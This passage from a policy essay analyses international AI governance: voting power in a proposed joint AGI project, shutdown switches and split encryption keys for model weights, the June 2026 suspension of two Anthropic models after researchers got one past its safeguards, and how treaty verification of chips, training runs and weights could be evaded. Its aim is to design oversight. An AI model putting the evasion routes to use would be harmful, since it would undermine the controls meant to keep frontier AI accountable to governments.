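| Use AI in war | Kept | Kept, if the treaty exempts military AI | Limited, because members decide together when to deploy the best models |
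| Control chips at home | Kept | Kept, but inspectors count or monitor them | Shared in the project's data centres |
| Set domestic rules for AI | Kept | Lost below an agreed minimum | Kept for everyday uses, lost for frontier training |
| Block decisions | Kept | Depends on the board's voting rule | Kept by the strongest member, mostly lost by the rest |

Giving up the same power would affect some states far more than others. A ban on independent frontier training would barely affect Kenya, but it would stop the United States from freely using its greatest advantage.

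Military use could cause the most trouble for a joint developer. Forethought's draft treaty has no separate rules for armed forces, but it requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including deploying a model. Read literally, that could prevent the Pentagon from using the project's newest model until the vote passed. An American president would almost certainly demand an exemption. If the other members granted one, China would have even less reason to trust the project.

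Companies would also receive some of the power, because the engineers who built the AI under contract would know far more about the models than the governments' representatives. The original Intelsat had a similar arrangement. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) recounts that an American company, Comsat, managed the satellite system for its first fifteen years, although other governments had votes from the beginning.

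### Who could outvote whom

Under the plan for Intelsat for AGI, votes would follow ownership stakes: 52 per cent for the United States, 15 for the other eight founders together, 10 for countries in good standing and 23 for later buyers. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. It would need support from others for major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes. These include who builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing.

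The United States could pass every ordinary decision alone, because 52 per cent is a majority, and block every major one, because the others couldn't reach two-thirds without it. Whether it could pass major decisions alone depends on which shares count. Companies can't vote their shares, and some of the 23 per cent may remain unsold for years. The draft is also unclear about the 10 per cent, because it reserves that stake for countries in good standing but promises influence over decisions only to members.

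The table assumes that the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, which gives each of them 1.875 votes.

| Which shares count | Total votes | US share | What the United States still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares count, and countries hold and vote all of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 votes, from all eight other founders or from a large buyer |
| All shares count, but only founders vote | 100 | 52.0% | All eight other founders |
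| All except the 10 per cent for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 votes, for example from five founders |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Nobody |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Nobody |

In the middle row, two-thirds of 90 is 60, so the United States needs 8 votes on top of its 52. When the total falls to 77, two-thirds is 51.3, so its 52 votes are enough.

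New Zealand's influence therefore depends on how unsold shares are counted. If they count towards the total but nobody votes them, New Zealand has a veto, because the United States needs 66.7 votes and reaches only 67 with all eight partners. If unsold shares are left out of the total, New Zealand may have no influence, because the United States needs no partners as long as the total is 78 or less. The United States might be able to keep the total that low by selling shares slowly or selling them to companies, because the draft does not list the timing of sales among the major decisions.

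Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second condition that would solve this problem. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to any major decision. The United States would then always need the support of at least five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty omits this condition, and without it the partners' influence could depend on an accounting rule.

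Even with the second condition, China's position would be weak. If it bought every share on offer, it would have between 23 and 26 per cent of the votes, less than the third needed to block a major decision, and it would not count as a founder. It could pay for nearly a quarter of the project and still not be able to stop any decision alone. From Beijing's point of view, joining on these terms would come close to delegating its AI policy to Washington and its allies.

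The original Intelsat had a simpler rule. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell after 60 days without agreement to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The European members could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. A similar rule for AI would always require a fixed number of partners' votes, however many shares remained unsold. China would still have no veto unless the drafters set that number high enough.

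### Shutdown switches and divided weights

Voting rules restrain the United States only if it obeys them. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and a president who lost a vote could send federal agents to take over the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes two technical limits.

The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that turn off the project's data centres. If the United States tried to seize AGI for itself, Canada or Japan could shut down the machines running it.

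The other limit is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody can use them unless six agree. Forethought mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together but a smaller group learns nothing about it. The secret here would most likely be the key that decrypts the weights.

The method is easiest to see with a secret that any two of three people can recover. Suppose the secret is 7. The designer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

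*y* = 7 + 3*x*

and gives each person one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of six, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

Under Forethought's version, six of the eight smaller founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. The United States would probably insist on holding the key to a second lock. The weights would then be available only when it and, for example, five of its partners agreed.

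Dividing the key protects weights in storage better than weights in use. To run a model, a data centre has to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. The divided key would not protect that copy, and a shutdown switch would not stop it from running on other machines. The partners would need sealed hardware that they had all inspected, and would have to trust that nobody had built in a backdoor.

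The switches also create dangers. Any of nine governments could shut down AI that hospitals and banks in all the member countries might depend on. One of them could do so because of a false alarm, a domestic quarrel or outside pressure, and a hacker would have nine targets. On the other hand, a small ally might never dare to use its switch against the United States, especially if doing so shut down its own services. Requiring two or three governments to act together would reduce the danger of a mistake but slow the response to a real seizure.

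Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse shared switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would leave the partners with much less power, because if ownership followed the founders' stakes, the other eight founders could destroy only about 22 per cent of the founders' chips and the United States could keep using the rest.

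Both limits protect the other founders from the United States, but China would have neither a switch nor a piece of the key. In a joint laboratory of equals like the one Goldstein and Salib propose, the United States and China could each hold a key, and starting a new model would require both. This would give Beijing a veto, but it would also let either government halt the laboratory during any dispute over trade or Taiwan.

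### What states outside have already lost

A state that finds the terms of membership harsh should compare them with the freedom it would have outside the system, not with perfect independence. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the European Union has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. States with so small a share already have to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind.

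A supplier can cut off access quickly, as happened in June 2026. The US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to *What is WAICO?* in the Indian newspaper Financial Express. Anthropic's announcements confirm both dates. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

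According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Washington had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's other models remained available. The government had acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic's tests found that several older and less capable models could identify the same flaws. This account comes from a company with a commercial interest in keeping its product on sale, and the order itself gave no details of the security concern.

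The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The order made no exception for allies. British, Japanese and Dutch users lost access along with everyone else, although their countries would be founders of Intelsat for AGI. The German broadcaster DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

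An eighteen-day interruption did little lasting damage because users could switch to other models, which would be harder for a government whose air defences relied on one model. Neither London nor Tokyo had a vote on the order or a right to advance warning.

Membership of a shared system would not necessarily have helped. Forethought's draft makes deploying a model a major decision, but does not specify whether withdrawing one is too. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States could cut off its partners with its own 52 per cent. A partner that wants protection from a repeat of June 2026 should insist that the treaty make withdrawal a major decision, and that some of the project's data centres abroad keep working if those in America stop.

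Open-weight models offer some independence without a treaty, but the supplier can still withhold the next version, and a licence can restrict use. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the American company Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses. They also expect security agencies to oppose the release of the most dangerous future models.

A state without frontier AI can therefore lose little by joining, or even gain overall, since it may receive a dependable supply of AI and a vote. The calculation is very different for China, which can build its own advanced models. The United States has the most independence to lose, which helps explain why designs meant to be acceptable to Washington require so little of it.

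### The case for AI sovereignty and the case against it

Many governments respond to this dependence by trying to control more of their AI supply at home. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, computing power, talent and energy that AI needs. In the strong form, all of these come from inside the country, while in the weak form trusted allies control some of them.

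The first argument for it is reliability. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a chip export rule that gave 18 countries nearly free access, capped sales to most of the world, and almost completely barred 25 adversaries. Frazier notes that this made the United States a less dependable supplier even for friendly states. Countries that had long been content with American technology began to reconsider, and Canada grew wary of buying F-35 fighter jets that Americans would maintain.

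Language gives states another reason to collect their own data. AI systems perform markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi because so much training data is in English, and foreign companies may have little commercial reason to correct this. With its own data, a state can have models that serve its citizens better. It also keeps financial and medical records out of foreign hands, which matters more now that AI can extract far more information from them.

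One objection is cost, because few countries can afford the power plants, chips and researchers. Those that try will probably favour large state-backed companies with military ties, so defence projects will attract money that could have gone to medicine or schools. Frazier also fears a security dilemma in which countries build their own data centres to avoid dependence, cooperate less, and so create the hostile world they feared.

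Strong AI sovereignty is out of reach for almost every state, including the United States and China, since both rely on foreign chips or chipmaking machines. In practice, most states can choose whom to depend on and on what terms. A group of medium-sized countries that builds its own models, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, would spread the dependence among partners of similar strength, none of which could easily bully the rest. Each member would have less control than a fully independent state, but probably more than it has as a customer of a foreign company.

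As a less ambitious first step, Frazier recommends that each government put a fixed share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5 per cent, into an independent domestic fund for public-interest AI. This would require no treaty and no loss of control. The fund could help hospitals and schools, but it would not reduce a supplier's power to cut off access, so it is not an alternative to a coordination system. Frazier's second proposal is closer to such a system. States would share technology by default and have to justify withholding it, and those that accepted more monitoring would get more advanced AI. He admits that this would require giving up some domestic control.

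### What one centre could do with the power

A strong joint developer would collect many of the powers that members give up, and the danger of concentrating them grows with the power of the AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI began to improve itself very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having decided to create one. A 52 per cent stake in the project would then carry the same share in governing the world.

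Such a centre could abuse its power over its own members or over outsiders. If the United States held two-thirds of the counted votes, it could declare China no longer in good standing without anyone else's agreement, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI, and so end China's AI-related trade with the members. The draft treaty would promise countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, but it is hard to see who would enforce that promise if the project had the only AGI in the world.

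A director or a small group of engineers might also seize control of the system and ignore the member governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing for such a power grab and for the theft of model weights. It also proposes special audits beyond normal government oversight, and a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at every stage of development. These precautions are sensible, but auditors who work for the project may be unable to stop its leaders. In a multinational project, each government could appoint its own auditors.

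A centre with a monopoly might also stifle rivals who have better or safer ideas. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI restricts large training runs elsewhere and lists the right to buy the most advanced chips as a benefit of membership. A researcher with a promising new method might have to ask permission from the organisation they would be competing with. Intelsat itself did not allow regional satellite systems at first, and when competitors did appear, they forced it to lower its prices.

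The third danger is simultaneous failure. If every member used models built on the same foundation, a hidden flaw could affect hospitals in Canada and power stations in Germany on the same day. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers could turn to other models, but a monopoly's customers would have had no alternative.

Forethought's main answer is that the members would restrain each other, because each would fear losing power to the rest and would demand safeguards before joining. It also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold technology from outsiders. These arguments are fairly convincing about abuse within the group, if the partners' votes count. They give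 China less reassurance, since nine allies might disagree about many things and still agree to hold it back.

A system could instead use separate, smaller organisations to build the AI, inspect the data centres and decide who receives the benefits, so that someone who broke the rules in one would not control the others. Dividing the building of AI itself would be riskier, because two or three competing projects could restart the race that the system was meant to end. But the monopoly could be narrower. Forethought suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially automating AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. It is unsure whether this is technically possible, and there is good reason for doubt, since a model that writes excellent software can probably also help to improve AI.

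A monopoly may also be unnecessary. Forethought has become more hesitant about an international AGI project, partly because the rapid self-improvement it feared may turn out weaker and partly because companies may have commercial reasons to make AI do what its users want. If so, members would give one centre a great deal of power for a small gain in safety. An inspectorate would then be the better choice, since it takes fewer powers and its mistakes would be smaller.

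Time limits are a further protection, and Intelsat shows that they can work. The interim agreement of 1964 required the United States to call new negotiations. These began in 1969, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from Comsat. Washington had expected to lose influence but accepted this to get the first agreement quickly.

Intelsat for AGI would also begin with an interim treaty, which the members would have to replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That deadline may be too late, because a state that had controlled AGI for five years might no longer need anything from its partners, and their right to leave would then be worth little. Intelsat's partners had more leverage in 1969, when a state that controlled communications satellites still needed other countries to build ground stations.

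Another Forethought proposal puts the negotiations much earlier. When AI reached an agreed level of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems ahead. A month is very short, given that the Intelsat talks took four years from the first conference to a treaty in force. The partners would do better to settle the permanent voting rules before anyone built AGI, while the United States still needed their chips, engineers and markets.

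## Commitment: checking compliance, cheating and leaving

A government that sincerely accepts the voting rules may still find two years later that it would gain by breaking the agreement, and its partners know this when they sign. The commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise believable when breaking it will later benefit whoever made it.

Verification is how members check that others keep the rules, and it helps if they can detect a breach in time to respond. A treaty's withdrawal clause sets out how a member may leave and how much notice it must give, so the notice period is the shortest time a member's promise holds. Verification and withdrawal clauses are both harder to design for AI than they were for nuclear missiles.

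### Why missile limits were easier to trust

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If Russia had secretly deployed another 50, it would have had about 3 per cent more warheads than the limit allowed, and the United States could still have retaliated with devastating force. Inspectors therefore only needed to catch large violations, which would have taken years and required factories, transport and launchers.

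AI leaves much less time to detect and respond to cheating. Verification protects a state only if the state can do both before the cheat gains a lasting advantage. Suppose a forbidden training run would give the cheat that advantage in 90 days. If the other state notices after 30 days and needs another 120 to restart its own programme, it catches up on day 150, which is 60 days too late. The same inspections would have been fast enough if the cheat had needed five years. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, wants monitors to check training runs while they are under way, because a state that finds out afterwards may face a model that its rival has already copied.

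AI work is also easier to hide. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector who finds a fermenter learns little. Daley takes this contrast from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe and places AI data centres between silos and fermenters. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but an operator can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model. A better training method is even easier to hide because it can fit in a text file.

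Finally, a short lead in AI may be decisive. If a few months' head start brought permanent superiority, a state might cheat even if it knew its partner would find out. In the earlier payoff example, early detection removed the temptation only because the cheating state could still lose the race. Nobody has shown that a short lead in AI brings permanent superiority, and a lead of about seven months has not given it to the United States. But a government that believes a short lead would be decisive has the same reason to cheat.

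### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find a way to eliminate atomic weapons. Only the United States had any, about nine bombs by the middle of that year.

A group led by Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, prepared the American position. They first considered a ban on bombs, with inspectors in every country's atomic plants. They rejected this because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess the intentions of governments that had strong reasons to mislead them.

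The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. States could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any state that opened its own uranium mine would reveal its purpose long before it had a bomb. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its soil. Forethought's plan for an AGI project offers less protection against such a seizure, since it would put half the computing power in the United States.

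Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June. He kept international ownership and inspection but added penalties for violations, and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Each would then pass its own laws to punish violations. The Soviet Union rejected international ownership and refused to give up its veto.

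Each side was asking the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs and had a large say in when the controls were good enough. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its main advantage, in return for a promise that nobody could check. The Soviet Union also worried that the Americans would still know how to build bombs after giving them up.

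At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but Western governments thought this too weak. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin may have wanted a bomb more than any agreement. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, days before the vote. Baruch's rule on the veto also gave Moscow a strong reason to refuse. It gained the United States little, because punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules.

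### Who would move first on AI

The same dispute has already begun over AI. Before the September 2026 summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States showed that its safety rules bound its own companies, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). American officials want proof of Chinese compliance before they slow down at all.

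Chinese officials also suspect that limits are meant to keep them behind. At the Geneva talks in 2024, they dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A proposal to inspect Chinese data centres while American companies kept training models would confirm that suspicion, much as Baruch's offer confirmed similar suspicions in Moscow.

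A staged AI agreement would therefore need concessions from both states at each stage. In the first, both could list their largest data centres on the same day. In the second, each could admit inspectors to one site, and the United States could allow the sale of a fixed number of chips. Equal steps may still burden the two states unequally, since a pause in training sets the leader back more and an inspection may reveal more about the follower's weaknesses. The two governments would have to negotiate what each gives in return for the other's concessions.

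The two governments should also agree in advance on how to tell that a stage is complete. For example, technicians from both countries could run hidden test jobs in each other's data centres, and the next stage would begin once the monitors had caught nine out of ten. Neither government could then keep its advantage indefinitely by calling the controls inadequate.

Delay in setting up inspections is a bigger problem for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. If American companies were free to train new models until the inspectors were ready, China could fall further behind with each month of preparation. Both states would need a rough limit from the start, such as a temporary halt to new data centres above a certain size, even if they could check it only by satellite.

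The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September requires much less of them. It has no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, and is the same kind of voluntary measure that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental war. Washington and Beijing can use it without much trust in each other, but it leaves the order of the later steps undecided.

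### What members could check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft of an AI treaty with inspections, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to control it. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and each of the two countries could also use its own intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance.

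The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is very strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit and Grok 4 nearly 500 times. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods keep raising what a given amount of computing can achieve. People could still use existing models.

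Inspectors would start with AI chips. Governments would find existing chips through company reports, sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

This last rule would stop a small company from cheating, but it would stop a state only if the missing chips were found. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A hundred such groups working together, or 1,600 chips, could reach it in about a week, ignoring delays from slow connections between them. Those chips would cost about $50 million, which is very little for a government.

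Tracking would be easier if the chips reported their own use, but each state would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the reporting device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that tamper-resistant chips do this reporting, each with two security processors, one from each bloc. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They would also station representatives of both blocs in the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand.

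If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that this sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If sampling has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single altered device, it has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000, and a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 5,000. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so sampling would probably expose a plan to train one on altered chips. It would do almost nothing to stop someone stealing a model's weights, because, as Aarne and Petrie note, one altered chip may be enough for that.

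Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists claims that a data centre might prove: that its chips are only running a finished model, not training a new one; that the model is the one that passed certain safety tests; or that a training run follows an agreed program and data. Amodo is testing a system that records the traffic entering and leaving a rack of chips, then repeats some of the work to see whether the results match. It sells this kind of engineering, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team attacking its equipment and publishing the failures.

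A limit on how companies divide their computing power would be harder to check than a ban on large runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing and report the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent under an agreement to slow down. They think basic audits would fail against a company determined to cheat, but stronger ones could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Such audits would expose a company that ignored the agreement, though perhaps not one that went slightly over its allowance. The auditors would also have to decide which research makes models more capable, and companies would dispute many of those decisions.

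### What would stay hidden

The largest gap in verification would be improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research and enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. An American researcher could probably report a secret project to a newspaper or a foreign inspector. A Chinese researcher seems much less likely to be able to do so safely, and Washington would know this when it signed.

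Training limits also miss some gains in ability. Many newer models do better when they use more computing power on each answer, so a state could get better results from a permitted model without any new training. Daley accepts training compute as a useful warning sign for now but expects that negotiators will have to replace it.

| What members want to check | How well they could check it | Main way to cheat |
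|---|---|---|
| Production of new AI chips | Well, because few factories can make them | A secret factory or altered devices |
| Large data centres | Well, from power use, satellites and inspections | Hiding a cluster inside a legitimate industrial site |
| Chips sold in the past | Moderately, from sales records and searches | Smuggling, or keeping many small groups of chips |
| A very large training run | Moderately today, better with monitored chips | Splitting the run among sites or countries |
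| What a declared data centre is computing | Partly, with tools still in testing | Disguising training as ordinary use |
| Research on better methods | Poorly | A small secret team |
| Copies of a model's weights | Hardly at all | Keeping a copy on a portable drive |

More inspection can make agreement harder. An inspector who studies a data centre's chips, connections and workload to rule out forbidden training may also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. The inspected state then restricts access, which raises doubts about compliance that opponents of the agreement use to demand more intrusive inspections. Daley fears that AI will speed up this cycle, because the software that finds violations in monitoring data can also extract secrets from it.

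He therefore wants systems that reveal whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected state see exactly what they collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this extra information in six narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that the method would work across a whole treaty against a hostile intelligence service.

Even with good instruments, governments must decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were necessary because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. If one of 20 unexplained tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. Scientists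 could not have said which chance was high enough. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, and an AI treaty could likewise end up covering only what is easy to detect.

### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could verify Soviet promises during the Cold War but cannot verify Chinese promises about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. He argued that a slowdown would therefore let China win, and said that China had already rejected one. In May he had called talks on common interests worthwhile but expected limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

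The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue the opposite in a two-part series for the online journal Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The first claim depends heavily on the second, because a state can gain by cheating in secret.

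Sacks is right, for now, about a complete halt, and even some people who want a deal agree. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the risk consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push the two presidents into an emergency agreement. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today.

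Sacks is less convincing when he treats this as permanent. The United States could not verify most Soviet promises in 1946 either. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues this shows that technical work can come before a political agreement, though there would not be twenty years to do it for AI. Chinese and Western researchers have begun this work together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine methods based on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and conclude that they vary in maturity and all need more testing.

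Governments have also spent very little on the problem. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The US budget is less than 0.25% of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost in 2028. China has no such central agency and divides the work among several ministries. Neither the US nor China could currently be sure that its own companies were keeping an agreement, let alone that the other country's companies were.

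A smaller agreement would need less proof of compliance. The China scholar Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal deal may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could make room for later work just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Daley considers an agreement in which each state declares its largest training runs in advance but remains free to carry them out. A state would gain less from breaking this rule than from breaking a ban, so its partner could tolerate more doubt about compliance. The agreement would not attract a leader who expected to win outright, because declaring a run would make it less of a surprise.

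### The right to leave

A government that is unsure how an agreement will turn out has good reason to want the option to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying outside is worth 50 to a state, while membership is worth 60 if the agreement works and 20 if it goes badly. The chance of it going badly is 30 per cent. If the state could never leave, joining would be worth 48 on average, and it would refuse. If it could leave a bad agreement and end up with 45, joining would be worth 55.5 on average, and it would join.

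But the state's partner can leave too. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the partner will leave for its own advantage, and this leaves the state with only 10, the value of joining falls to 46.4. A longer notice period gives the state more time to prepare. If it raises that 10 to 40, but slows the state's own exit and so reduces its payoff from leaving from 45 to 40, joining is worth 51.2 and the state signs after all. The best notice period therefore depends on whether a state fears being trapped more than being abandoned.

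Finke surveyed the main agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea |
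| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
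| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Nobody |

The United States appears in this table more often than any other country. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states, and it has left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether an American commitment would outlast the president who made it. Harris thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to approve it, and he expects an emergency deal between two leaders instead. Such a deal would be even less durable, because the next president could drop it more easily than a treaty.

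Even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause, a state could sometimes leave without the consent of all the other members. International law normally requires that consent, unless the treaty's nature or its drafters' intentions imply a right to leave. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also release a state from the treaty. Finke thinks an outside state coming close to overtaking the members in AI might count as such a change.

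For an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit training compute, Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving. He imagines an outside state that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave before that state catches up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. If construction became faster, the notice period would have to be even shorter. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

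A notice period derived this way protects members against an outsider but not against each other. China or the United States would already have its data centres on the day it gave notice and could prepare a training run while it waited. Four months is also more than half of the present American lead. The state left behind needs to know how long it would take to restart its own programme, which cannot be inferred from the speed of construction elsewhere.

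Finke would also set a five-year term for the whole agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit on training. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A fixed term makes signing less frightening, and it may make withdrawal less tempting, since a dissatisfied state can wait for the term to end. However, companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the last year preparing to race.

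The draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. According to an essay on the draft from the same institute, MIRI, a departing state would have twelve months to help disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware. These terms make the promise more credible, but a state that left would have less than it had when it joined. Neither great power is likely to sign them unless it already believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

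### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's plutonium declarations did not match the evidence and asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Article X requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

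In that first crisis the notice period gave diplomats time to make an offer, as its drafters intended. It failed in January 2003, when North Korea announced that it would be out the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Several of these problems have simple legal remedies. An AI treaty could require a state that cancels its withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave again. It could also forbid withdrawal while inspectors are investigating a suspected breach, and let inspections continue until a withdrawal takes effect. Similarly, under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, a withdrawing member that is fighting an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

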